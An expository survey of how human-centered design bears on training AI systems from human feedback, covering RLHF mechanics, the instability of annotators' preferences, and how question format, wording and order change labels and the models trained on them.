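# Human-centered design of AI systems that learn from people

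## Human-centered design and learning from people

In human-centered design, designers study the people who will use a system or be affected by it, test early versions with them, and revise. The approach developed around office software in the 1980s and is now relevant to AI systems trained on what people choose, rate, click or say. For example, developers train assistants such as ChatGPT partly on comparisons in which people saw two answers and picked the one they thought was better. The layout of the screen, the wording of the question and the selection of people who answer can all influence those choices, and therefore how the assistant responds.

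### Human-centered design and its relatives

Gould and Lewis (1985) gave human-centered design its best-known form in *Designing for usability*. They argued that designers should focus on users early and continually, measure how people actually use a system, and work iteratively by testing and modifying simulations, prototypes and the real product. In *Revisiting Usability's Three Key Principles*, Cockton (2008) reads these principles closely and shows that they are more demanding than they seem. The focus on users meant direct contact through interviews and observation, ideally with a panel of users inside the design team. Measurement meant figures such as learning time, error rates and requests for help, with target values that the team set beforehand. Gould and Lewis also surveyed people who came to talks on human factors at IBM and found that the principles were not always intuitive to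 designers.

The international standard for the field is ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), which ISO reviewed and confirmed in 2025. It defines human-centered design as an approach that aims to make interactive systems more usable by focusing on their use and applying knowledge from ergonomics and usability research. A system is usable to the extent that particular people can reach particular goals in a particular setting effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction. The standard uses the word "human" rather than "user" because it also covers effects on people who don't use the system.

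Cockton doubts that the three principles earned their reputation. The main success story of 1985 was an IBM voicemail system, but work on it began before its designers had formulated the principles, so the project was hardly a test of them. Cockton also thinks that few if any of the published cases show the first two principles at work. This seems a fair objection to the claim that the principles ensure good systems. It is a weaker objection to the more modest argument for iteration, which ISO also makes, that many needs emerge only during development because people express them better when they have a possible solution in front of them. The voicemail project offers a small example. During testing, a user suggested a feature to remind sender and recipient that a message still needed action, and IBM added it. Cockton replies that basic knowledge of human memory could have led the team to this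 feature without the test. That may be true, but it had not done so before the user suggested it.

Human-centered design is closely related to usability testing, value sensitive design and participatory design. Usability testing is one of its methods, in which evaluators watch people attempt tasks and record what goes wrong. A team can run such tests without asking whether it is building the right thing. Value sensitive design, which Friedman, Kahn and Borning present in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, starts from values such as privacy or informed consent and examines how a technology supports or hinders them for both direct and indirect stakeholders. Participatory design gives the people affected a part in design decisions. In *Scandinavian Design*, Ehn bases it on the democratic ideal that everyone should have an equal say in decisions about their own life.

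The ISO standard is less demanding than that ideal. Under it, users should be actively involved, but they can do this by taking part in design, supplying data or evaluating solutions. A project can therefore follow the standard while the developer makes every decision. People paid to judge AI outputs are usually involved by supplying data.

### One judgment, from prompt to retrained assistant

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from an observation much like the one behind iterative design. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but people can often tell which of two answers is better, and they find this far easier than writing a good one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) traces the modern method to a 2017 experiment in which Christiano and colleagues had people compare short clips of agents playing Atari games. OpenAI's InstructGPT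 (2022) set the standard recipe for language models, and ChatGPT followed it closely.

A newly trained language model only continues text. Before people judge its answers, developers fine-tune it on example questions and answers, about 10,000 in the early method, until it replies like an assistant.

Lambert gives an example prompt from a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day, with two possible responses. Response A acknowledges the stress, suggests doing one quick practice run and choosing one or two main points, and says it is okay to rest. Response B tells the user that they will be fine and should practice, sleep and stop overthinking. Suppose an annotator, whom the developer has recruited (usually for pay) to judge outputs, sees both responses side by side and clicks A.

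The software stores each comparison as a prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. The interface often collects more. An early interface at Anthropic let annotators rate the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale and add notes, but Lambert reports that the developers reduced the scale to a binary signal to train the reward model. InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine responses at a time, and the developers split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. Each comparison records only that the annotator preferred one response to the other, and both may have been poor.

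Next the developer trains a reward model on many such comparisons. This is a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into one number, the score r. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects scores to choices:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to the range between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the further A's score rises above B's, the closer the probability comes to 1. The odds of choosing A equal e raised to the power of the score gap. If 75% of choices go to A, the odds are 3 to 1, so the gap is ln 3, or about 1.1. Scores of 1.1 and 0 fit these choices, and so do 101.1 and 100. Because only the difference between scores matters, a high score does not by itself mean that the answer is good.

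Each record holds only one click, so that 75% appears only across many records. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded clicks as probable as possible. The penalty for each record is −ln P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. With a gap of 1.1, the penalty is 0.29 for a click on A and 1.39 for a click on B. When three clicks in four go to A, the average penalty is 0.56, the lowest that any gap can produce. If the reward model doubled the gap to 2.2, which predicts that 90% choose A, the average would rise to 0.65.

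The final stage needs no annotators. The assistant generates answers to a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT, after 33,000 for the reward model), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score is only a stand-in for what people would say, and an assistant that training pushes too hard toward it will drift into answers that score well without being good. Developers therefore subtract a penalty. In simplified form, they maximize

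average score − β × KL(new assistant, starting assistant)

where the KL divergence measures how far the assistant's output probabilities have moved from where they began, and β sets how much that movement costs. Some later methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the assistant on the pairs directly. They still need the comparisons.

If many annotators chose as this one did, the next anxious user will get something closer to response A. Developers then often repeat the cycle, because comparisons work best when the responses come from the current model or a closely related one. Meta collected comparisons for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages.

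### What the click leaves out

The training algorithm receives the annotator's click but not the reason for it. The annotator may have liked A's warmth or its more specific advice, or may have been swayed by its length, its first sentence, or its position on the left. Lambert lists length and the influence of a response's opening words among the known biases in preference data. If annotators choose longer responses often enough, for whatever reason, the reward model will tend to score longer responses higher, and the retrained assistant will write more.

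The 75% is just as ambiguous. Every annotator might pick A three times in four, or three quarters of them might always want warmth while the rest always want bluntness. The formula gives a gap of 1.1 in both cases, even though the two groups would need different assistants.

Usability testers can ask people to think aloud, but the algorithm cannot. Cockton highlights a distinction, already present in Gould and Lewis, between finding out whether a design misses its targets and finding out why. RLHF involves plenty of measurement and iteration, but it mostly lacks information about why a design misses its targets, unless the developer builds a way to collect it.

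So a good deal depends on choices that the developer makes around the click. Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, complains that research on training AI from feedback treats the interface as an implementation detail, and sets out a model that runs from the sampling of outputs, through their display, to the feedback that people return. Lambert agrees that the effects of small interface changes have had little study. Shi's model describes the screen well but has no stage for choosing who sits in front of it, or for what happens when those people disagree. A fuller list has six decisions, and each could have changed the fate of response A:

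- What is shown. Against a warmer or more practical rival than B, the same response might have lost.
- What is asked. "Which is kinder?" and "Which will make the presentation go better?" can have different answers, and people often form a preference only while answering.
- How people can answer. In the Atari experiment annotators could press a key for a tie and another for "can't tell". A forced choice between two responses turns both of those states of mind into a preference.
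- Who is asked. An annotator working through a queue is not the person with a presentation tomorrow.
- How answers are combined. A single score for everyone gives A its lead of 1.1, and the quarter who wanted bluntness get warmth too.
- Who may change the result. If the retrained assistant turns out to be cloying, somebody has to have the standing to say so and the power to alter it.

### Human feedback in 2026

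Human comparisons now play a smaller role in training language models than they did when ChatGPT appeared. Lambert divides post-training, the stages that follow a model's initial training on large amounts of text, into instruction tuning, preference tuning (which includes RLHF) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the last, a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem, for example, so people don't have to say which solution they prefer. DeepSeek trained R1, a 2025 reasoning model, with large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable problems and used reward models for general preferences only in the last stage.

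When no program can check an answer, an AI judge can often replace the human annotator. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), an early large-scale example, people wrote a list of principles, and a language model used one or more of them to choose between two responses. More recently, developers have turned to rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge model uses to score each response to a particular prompt. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preference comparisons as the two dominant forms of supervision in domains without automatic checks. People still choose the principles, and domain experts sometimes write the rubrics, so the question of whom to ask now arises when these texts are drafted rather than when responses are annotated.

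Price explains much of the shift. Lambert estimates that one human preference judgment costs from about $1 to more than $10, while one AI judgment costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI judgments are consistent but carry systematic biases into the trained model. More data averages out noise but doesn't remove a shared bias. The rule is rough, because the biases toward length and strong openings also appear in data from people.

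AI feedback has not replaced human data, and many companies regard their human data as a serious competitive advantage. Some researchers send the hard cases to people and the rest to a model. Developers also pay people to write prompts and to work on tasks at the edge of what models can do. Even a small contract for human comparisons may cost around $500,000 and run for six weeks. Lambert notes that it is not publicly known how much of the preference data behind the newest assistants comes from people rather than other models.

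## When an answer expresses a preference

A developer might pay $10 for a comparison to learn which of two responses an annotator prefers. The annotator may have had no preference before seeing the responses, and may still have none after reading them. Psychologists and survey researchers have studied this problem since the 1960s. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply that research to RLHF and argue that the answers it relies on often aren't preferences.

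### Four kinds of answer

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported on people who had answered the same political questions months apart. On several issues, their earlier and later answers were so weakly related that many people might as well have answered at random. They seem to have had no opinion but answered anyway. Later survey research, which Ghafouri and colleagues review, suggests that people give such answers, called non-attitudes, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Offering "I don't know" as an option can dramatically change a survey's results.

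People can also care about a question without having an answer ready. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 students pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. The students chose the bet they would rather play, and about an hour later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Somebody who prefers the safer bet should ask more for it. Yet 127 of the 173 students put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one.

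The reversals went mostly one way, whereas carelessness would produce them in both directions. Students who had chosen the safer bet priced the riskier one higher 83% of the time, while students who had chosen the riskier bet priced the safer one higher only 6% of the time. The students weren't indifferent between the bets either, since they reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them. Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward, and that choosing has no such starting point. When 14 students played for real money, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before they gave their final ones, the 83% fell to 56% but the pattern remained. Lichtenstein and Slovic found it again among casino patrons in Las Vegas, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*.

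In his 1995 article *The construction of preference*, Slovic drew the general lesson that people often don't have a complete ranking of their options before they are asked. They form a preference while answering, from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. Such a preference isn't worthless, and the IBM user's request for a voicemail reminder may have been one. But a different question, or the same one on another day, could have led to a different preference.

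An answer can also be an artifact of the task, for example when an annotator misunderstands the scale or clicks without reading. What remains are settled preferences. These should survive a change of day, wording or order, and they should fit with the person's related attitudes and predict what the person does. Ghafouri and colleagues propose to treat the four kinds differently:

| Kind of answer | What a developer can learn from it | Proposed treatment |
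|---|---|---|
| Settled preference | What this person values | Train on it, and keep track of differences between people |
| Constructed preference | Which considerations stood out on this occasion | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Non-attitude | Nothing about the person's values | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Artifact of the task | That something is wrong with the task or the annotator's attention | Fix the task or screen annotators |

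The boundaries are blurry. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences mainly by whether the content gives anyone a reason to prefer one thing to another.

### Two premises of RLHF

RLHF as developers usually practice it assumes that annotators have preferences about the responses they see, that the task captures those preferences, and that combining many answers recovers the truth when annotators disagree. Many researchers have criticized the assumption about combining answers, because disagreement may reflect different values. Ghafouri and colleagues question whether the preferences exist and whether the task captures them. If they are right, a fairer way of combining answers won't solve the problem, and an assistant tailored to one person may have no stable preferences to fit.

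They do not claim that all annotation fails in this way, since most annotators probably have a stable preference and report it when one response is clearly better than the other. They worry more about judgments of harm, political neutrality or emotional support, which resemble the questions that survey researchers had trouble with.

A developer can't tell from a single click whether the person had a preference. To find out, the developer has to ask again later, in different words or with the responses in a different order, and see whether the answer changes.

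Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats of this kind in two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked to language models and scored the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

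In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM pairs, the prompt, the response and the model were all identical. Ghafouri and colleagues read each case and classed 25 (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a real but unsettled view. One person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They interpreted this as a constructed preference, as the answer could seem balanced on one occasion and evasive on another. Another person gave scores of 47 and 1 to a response that only repeated the prompt, which they classed as an artifact.

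They also simulated small panels of PluriHarms annotators to see whether inconsistency affects the result. According to their main text, dropping the less consistent annotators switched the majority verdict between harmful and not harmful for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent annotators also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average.

### A greeting scored 10, 50 and 100

One person in PRISM wrote "Hello", received the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and on three occasions scored it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, because they cannot think of any preference that would lead someone to score a polite greeting across the entire scale.

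The scores may also have depended on which responses appeared together. At the start of each conversation, PRISM showed up to four responses from different models at once. A person might give the same greeting a 10 beside three warmer ones and a 100 beside three broken ones, and could still have a settled preference for warm greetings. RLHF normally trains on comparisons, and each comparison would record that preference correctly. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report what else was on the screen, but PRISM includes the scores of the competing responses, so somebody could check.

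A few of the exact repeats may have been on the screen at the same time. After the opening turn, PRISM showed two responses from the same model, which could be identical. One of the 44 cases is a long reply about investment tips that scored 100 and 50. It seems unlikely that one person received it word for word in two separate conversations. If both copies appeared together, the scores show how someone rates identical texts presented as alternatives, not test-retest consistency, which requires a second rating on a later occasion.

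The slider also adds some noise. Participants never saw a number, so they could not aim for the score they had given before, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that such a scale makes one person's scores less consistent. This might explain a drift of 15 points, but hardly a jump from 10 to 100. Under either explanation, a developer should not treat the raw score as a measure of how good the greeting was. The comparisons would still be informative unless the person had no preference.

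### Problems with the counts

Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 cases because the scores differed, so the 57% describes failures, not annotation in general. They acknowledge this but don't report how many exact repeats received similar scores. Their method also partly determined the result. Coders asked whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content and, if not, leaned toward calling the answer a non-attitude. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes.

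A more serious problem with the broader counts is that only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM involved the same response. In the other 71, the person had scored two different responses, nearly always to an identical prompt, and may simply have liked one better. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs count as comparable: it is 55% instead of 20% in an appendix that uses a wider pool of PRISM pairs.

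The 673 PluriHarms pairs come from seven pairs of requests, each rated by up to 100 people. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each original request, from benign to clearly harmful, and kept at most two of them, so similar requests may differ in harm by design. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of the seven pairs differed in a way that should affect the rating. In about 106 of the 240 cases they counted as inconsistent, the annotator's scores agreed with their own judgment of which request was more harmful.

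That leaves three pairs of requests that one researcher considered equivalent, and for these, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. This is better evidence, though it depends on that researcher's judgment. Such differences were most common (24%) for two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one person scored 100 and 0. Annotators as a group rated one request 15 points higher, so they may have noticed a difference that the researcher did not.

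For the 18.6% figure, Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by how widely a person's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, relative to random sets of that person's scores. They did not use repeated questions. By this measure, someone who scores every request about self-harm near 100 looks more consistent than someone who distinguishes mild requests from serious ones. This might explain why the "consistent" annotators gave higher harm ratings. The 18.6% probably combines two results from an appendix. When panels came only from the more consistent half of the annotators, 17 of the 150 verdicts (11%) flipped, and when they came only from the less consistent half, 11 flipped. Together these make 28, or 18.7%.

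### Asking the same people again

Deliberately repeating a comparison provides cleaner evidence. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which people compared responses to questions they had asked ChatGPT. For each question, a model had written one response with access to the person's stored memories and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favored the same response in 51 cases, or 68%. They did so in 74% of the pairs where they had first called a response "much better" and 59% of those where they had called it "slightly better".

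With only ten people, the gap between 74% and 59% could easily be due to chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the 24 changes may involve ties rather than reversals. Still, these participants had more reason than most annotators to hold a preference, because the questions were their own.

It is tempting to conclude that a third of the answers were non-attitudes, but the 68% fits very different explanations. Leave ties aside and suppose that a share s of the answers were fixed and the rest were coin tosses. Two coin tosses agree half the time, so

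agreement = s + (1 − s)/2

and 68% agreement means that s is 36%. Nearly two thirds of the answers would then be non-attitudes. Now suppose instead that everybody leaned toward one response in each pair and chose it 80% of the time. Agreement would be 0.8² + 0.2², which is also 68%, and there would be no non-attitudes at all. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to ask each question more than twice.

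Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, did so with a moral question, asking people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, given eight facts about each, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. Six of the cases came up twice in every session. The results cover 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. On average, people departed from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. By the same arithmetic as before, a 20% rate corresponds to agreement of roughly 68% or slightly more, about what the test with ChatGPT questions found.

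Answers were less stable on cases that the person found difficult, and among people who took more of the facts into account, so the changes were not just random clicking. Some participants relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, in which case a developer should trust their early answers, or working out what they thought, in which case the late answers are better. Keswani and colleagues could not tell which from the choices alone, and recommend asking people for their reasons.

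The reasons people give for their choices are not fully reliable either. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 annotators choose between pairs of responses and then explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen. In 91% of these trials, they didn't report the switch, and some defended the rejected response with details from its text. The switch came after they had chosen, so it doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary, and some annotators wrote explanations that fit their real choice. But a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the annotator had a settled preference.

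### What unstable answers do to training

A defender of RLHF could accept all of this and reply that training tolerates noise. Suppose again that 75% of annotators choose response A, which gives it a lead of 1.1 in the reward model. If a third of all the answers were coin tosses, 87.5% of the rest must have favored A. Those answers alone would have given A a lead of 1.9, so the noise reduces A's lead but doesn't reverse it.

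People without a preference distort the result when they lean the same way. Suppose a third of annotators have no preference and click on whichever response is longer, while 70% of the rest prefer A. If B is longer, A gets 70% of two thirds of the clicks, or about 47%, and loses. Collecting more answers from such annotators would not correct this.

Richer statistical models that estimate each annotator's reliability and each item's difficulty might account for much of this variation. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models are useful, and that somebody who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a developer can defensibly train on. They reply, however, that the same 75% could come from a person with no preference or from one who responds to the wording, and that these cases call for different remedies. This seems right, but the point is weaker when the developer already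 knows what is influencing people's answers. A model can include a term for length and subtract its effect, but it cannot do this for a cue that nobody has recorded.

Wu tested how labeling errors affect a reward model by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a growing share of real training records. The average gap between the two responses' scores halved when 16% of the records were swapped for a small model and 33% for a larger one. Annotators who guess are wrong only half the time, so 16% corresponds to about a third of annotators guessing. The reward model's agreement with human choices, which is the usual check, barely revealed the problem, falling by less than one percentage point when 10% of the records were swapped. Swapping the closest pairs did far more harm than swapping the same number of clear ones. This is a concern because people also seem to change their minds most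 on close calls.

Developers shouldn't necessarily drop inconsistent annotators, because nobody has yet shown that doing so produces a better assistant. Ghafouri and colleagues call this an open question. In PluriHarms, their filter would have removed the more permissive raters and left a stricter view of harm, which may or may not be an improvement.

They argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistency, because it persists among people who pass attention checks. The kidney study supports them on attention checks. Age, education, politics and other traits also predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't screen for it in advance. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. At that price, the test is worthwhile even for a developer who doubts their figures.

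### Different readings of "helpful"

Repeating a question cannot catch every problem. Suppose three annotators see the two responses to the user who was panicking about a presentation, and the instructions ask which is more helpful. One takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and the third easy to act on. Each will probably interpret it the same way next week. Their test-retest consistency could be perfect, and changing the order of the responses might make no difference, because these checks compare each person's answers only with that same person's other answers.

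Three reliable annotators might agree on which response is more supportive and which is easier to act on, yet disagree in their answers because they understood a word in the question differently. The developer would see the disagreement and might conclude that they have different values. If people want different things from an assistant, it may make sense to give them different assistants, but if they have only understood a word differently, the developer should rewrite the question. The training data doesn't show which of these happened. *Understanding Hidden Context in Preference Learning*, by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, uses "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the data, including the use of different criteria.

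To find such differences, a developer has to compare people. Psychometricians look for questions that two groups answer differently even though their members otherwise answer alike. Interviewers can ask annotators what they took the question to mean, much as usability testers ask people to think aloud. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that using both methods would add at least 50% to the cost of annotation, compared with 5–10% for simply repeating questions. A developer on a tight budget is therefore more likely to find the annotators who clicked at random than those who understood the question differently.

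## How the form and wording of a question change the answer

Annotators who understand a question the same way may still answer it differently when its display on the screen changes. Survey researchers have studied such effects for decades, and several of the effects also occur in labeling.

The response format is the set of answers that a screen accepts, such as a click on A or B, or a score from 1 to 7 for each response. A forced choice has no option for "equal" or "can't tell", so even an annotator who sees no difference has to pick a response. Different wordings of a question, such as "Which is kinder?" and "Which will make the presentation go better?", can lead people to consider different things. An order effect is a change in the answer caused by position or sequence. People may choose the same reply more often when it appears on the left of the screen, and a mildly rude tweet may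 seem harmless after ten vicious ones.

Developers sometimes treat question formats as interchangeable. Lambert describes a simple recipe in which they collect a score for each response, pair the highest-scoring response with a random lower-scoring one, and train on the pair as if someone had compared the two. This assumes that a person who gives response A a 5 and response B a 4 would also choose A over B.

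### Ratings against comparisons

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested that assumption on 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. They hired 26 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Half scored single answers from 1 to 7, and the other half saw two answers together and chose one or "equal". Four workers judged each item, and the researchers combined three of those judgments for their analysis. They converted the scores into implied comparisons by counting the higher-scoring answer as the winner and identical scores as "equal". GPT-3.5-Turbo also did both tasks on about 42,000 pairs.

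The two formats gave different verdicts on nearly 60% of pairs. (The paper's introduction gives 58% for people and 59.4% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, but its tables have these figures the other way round.)

| Verdicts from scores and from comparisons | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| "Equal" in one format, a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

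About three quarters of the human disagreements between the two formats involve a tie in only one of them. When Bansal and colleagues measured how well one worker agreed with three others on comparisons, they gave half a point when only one side called a tie, and got 62.7%. By that rule, the two formats agree 63% of the time. So much of the disagreement may have arisen because different workers used each format. But two panels of three should agree more often than one worker and a panel, so the format probably had some effect too. The evidence from GPT-3.5-Turbo is cleaner because the same model answered in both formats. It rarely picked opposite winners but often called a tie in only one format, partly because Bansal and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and recorded "equal" if the verdict flipped.

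They then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca wrote 64 answers and a reward model picked one. Workers judged the picks against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, with a tie counting as half a win. When workers compared answers directly, Alpaca won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with the one trained on scores and 45.1% with the one trained on comparisons. When workers scored each answer separately, the reward model trained on scores improved on plain Alpaca by 5.0 points and the one trained on comparisons by 4.3.

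Bansal and colleagues conclude that a model looks better when developers test it in the format they trained it on, but their evidence is strong for only one format. Training on comparisons gave a clear advantage in the comparison test, but the gap in the scoring test was 0.7 points over 553 instructions, which could easily be due to chance. Comparisons may simply have produced the better reward model, and the scoring test may not have been sensitive enough to show it, since scores produce more ties and every tie moves a win rate closer to 50%.

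In a later experiment, the same people used both formats. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, to score 150 paintings from 1 to 5. After two days' rest, the specialists compared pairs of the same paintings. All five specialists in a genre agreed on 42.4% of the direct comparisons, but on only 28.7% of the comparisons implied by their scores. One reason is that people use scales differently, and two people who rank paintings identically can still give them very different scores. The specialists' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of each specialist's scores that were 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%.

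The specialists compared the paintings after scoring them, so familiarity with the paintings may have helped. The comparisons also took 108 of the specialists' 115 hours, because 50 paintings require 50 scores but form 1,225 pairs, of which Zhao and colleagues used half. Comparisons alone could not place the paintings on the 1-to-5 scale, so Zhao and colleagues took the order mainly from the comparisons and set the scale using a few paintings on which the specialists' scores agreed.

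### "No preference" and "slightly better"

With a "no preference" button, annotators don't have to invent a difference between two responses. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), two groups of annotators compared 209 pairs of responses and marked one response in each pair as better than, the same as or worse than the other. The groups agreed on 70% of the pairs and gave opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. In the remaining quarter, one group preferred one of the responses and the other group marked them as the same.

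Davidson's extension of the Bradley–Terry formula, which Zhao and colleagues use, shows what a forced choice does to such cases. Write a for e^(r_A) and b for e^(r_B). Then

P(A) = a / (a + b + ν√(ab)) and P(tie) = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab))

where ν sets how readily people call a tie. Suppose response A has the familiar lead of 1.1, so that a is three times b, and ν is 1. Then 52% choose A, 17% choose B and 30% call a tie. The people who do choose still split 3 to 1, so a developer who discards the ties, as Bansal and colleagues did in training, recovers the correct lead from fewer answers. Under a forced choice, the undecided 30% act like the annotators without a preference described earlier: they shrink A's lead to about 0.7 if they split evenly, and nearly erase it if they all click on B because it is longer.

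The tie button has drawbacks too. One of the painting specialists never called a tie, while another did so for about a quarter of the pairs. Those who used ties more agreed less with the rest. A tie can also mean several things. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a large evaluation of language models in several languages, instructed annotators to choose "Both are equal" only if necessary, but also when they could not analyze the responses or when both were garbage. The separate "can't tell" key in the Atari experiment avoided some of this confusion.

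A strength scale, with options such as "slightly better" and "much better", helps a developer find the close calls. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested models only on the "much better" choices because the "slightly better" ones were so inconsistent when people repeated them. This gives a cleaner test, but it doesn't show how a model handles the pairs that people found difficult. People may also draw the line between "slightly better" and "much better" in different places, just as the specialists did between 4 and 5.

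### Five versions of a hate speech task

*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) examined how the design of a labeling screen affects the model trained on the resulting labels. It built on an experiment in *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022), in which annotators labeled tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. Annotators called 41.3% of the tweets hate speech when a single screen offered all three labels, 46.6% when they answered a separate question about hate speech first, and 39.3% when they answered the question about offensive language first.

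Question order may not be the main cause. *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, a set of slides by the same team (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022), explains that a "yes" to hate speech ended the questions about a tweet in one version, while a "no" to offensive language ended them in the other. Both results are consistent with some annotators giving the answer that saved a click. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) reports that effort had a similar effect when people reviewed supposedly AI-generated labels. They corrected the labels less often when they had to supply the right value themselves.

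The order in which annotators see tweets may also affect how they label them. In a preliminary result from the slides, annotators called the same group of tweets hate speech 51% of the time after seeing less hateful tweets, and 33% of the time after seeing more hateful ones.

Kern and colleagues removed the shortcut by asking about both labels for every tweet. They recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific and randomly assigned them to five versions of the task. For each version, they collected three judgments on each of 3,000 tweets. Everyone read the same definitions and examples.

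| Version | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| A: one screen, tick either label, both or neither | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B: two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C: two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D: hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E: offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

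Version D produced a quarter more hate speech labels than version A. Versions B and C, which differ only in order, were 1.4 points apart. This supports the suspicion about the shortcut, although the tweets and the labeling rules also differed from those in the earlier experiment. In D and E, annotators used each label less when it came in the second half of the task. Kern and colleagues suggest fatigue, and Beck reports a later study in which annotators used both labels slightly less as they worked through their tweets. Version A, which needs the fewest clicks, had the lowest rates for both labels. Kern and colleagues suspect that it is the version most people use in practice.

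They then trained BERT, an older language model often used to classify text, ten times on the labels from each version and tested it on tweets it had not seen. For offensive language, models trained on version A did worst, with a balanced accuracy of 77%, compared with 79–80% for the others. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on tweets with the label and the accuracy on tweets without it. A developer could easily overlook that gap, but the models' predictions differed more. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, models trained on versions B to E agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90, but with models trained on version A at 0.68 to 0.75. Models did no better on test labels from their own version, so the advantage that Bansal and colleagues reported for matching formats does not seem to hold generally.

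None of the five versions changed the wording of the definitions. In a classic example from survey research, people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" or "allow" cigarette advertisements on television. Such wording effects are larger for opinions than for facts, so questions about helpfulness or harm may be more prone to them. What comes before the question may also matter. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), 60 people who went through an added step about lived experience gave an average harm rating of 3.12, compared with 2.78 among 44 people who did not.

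### AI judges

The design of a labeling task can also change an AI judge's answers, even though the judge doesn't get tired or try to save clicks. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven language models in 12 versions of the task. The versions differed in whether the model judged both labels together, saw tweets singly or in batches of six, and had to state its confidence. When a model repeated the same version, the median agreement between its labels was 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. Between versions, the median fell to 0.76. The share of tweets labeled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and the version.

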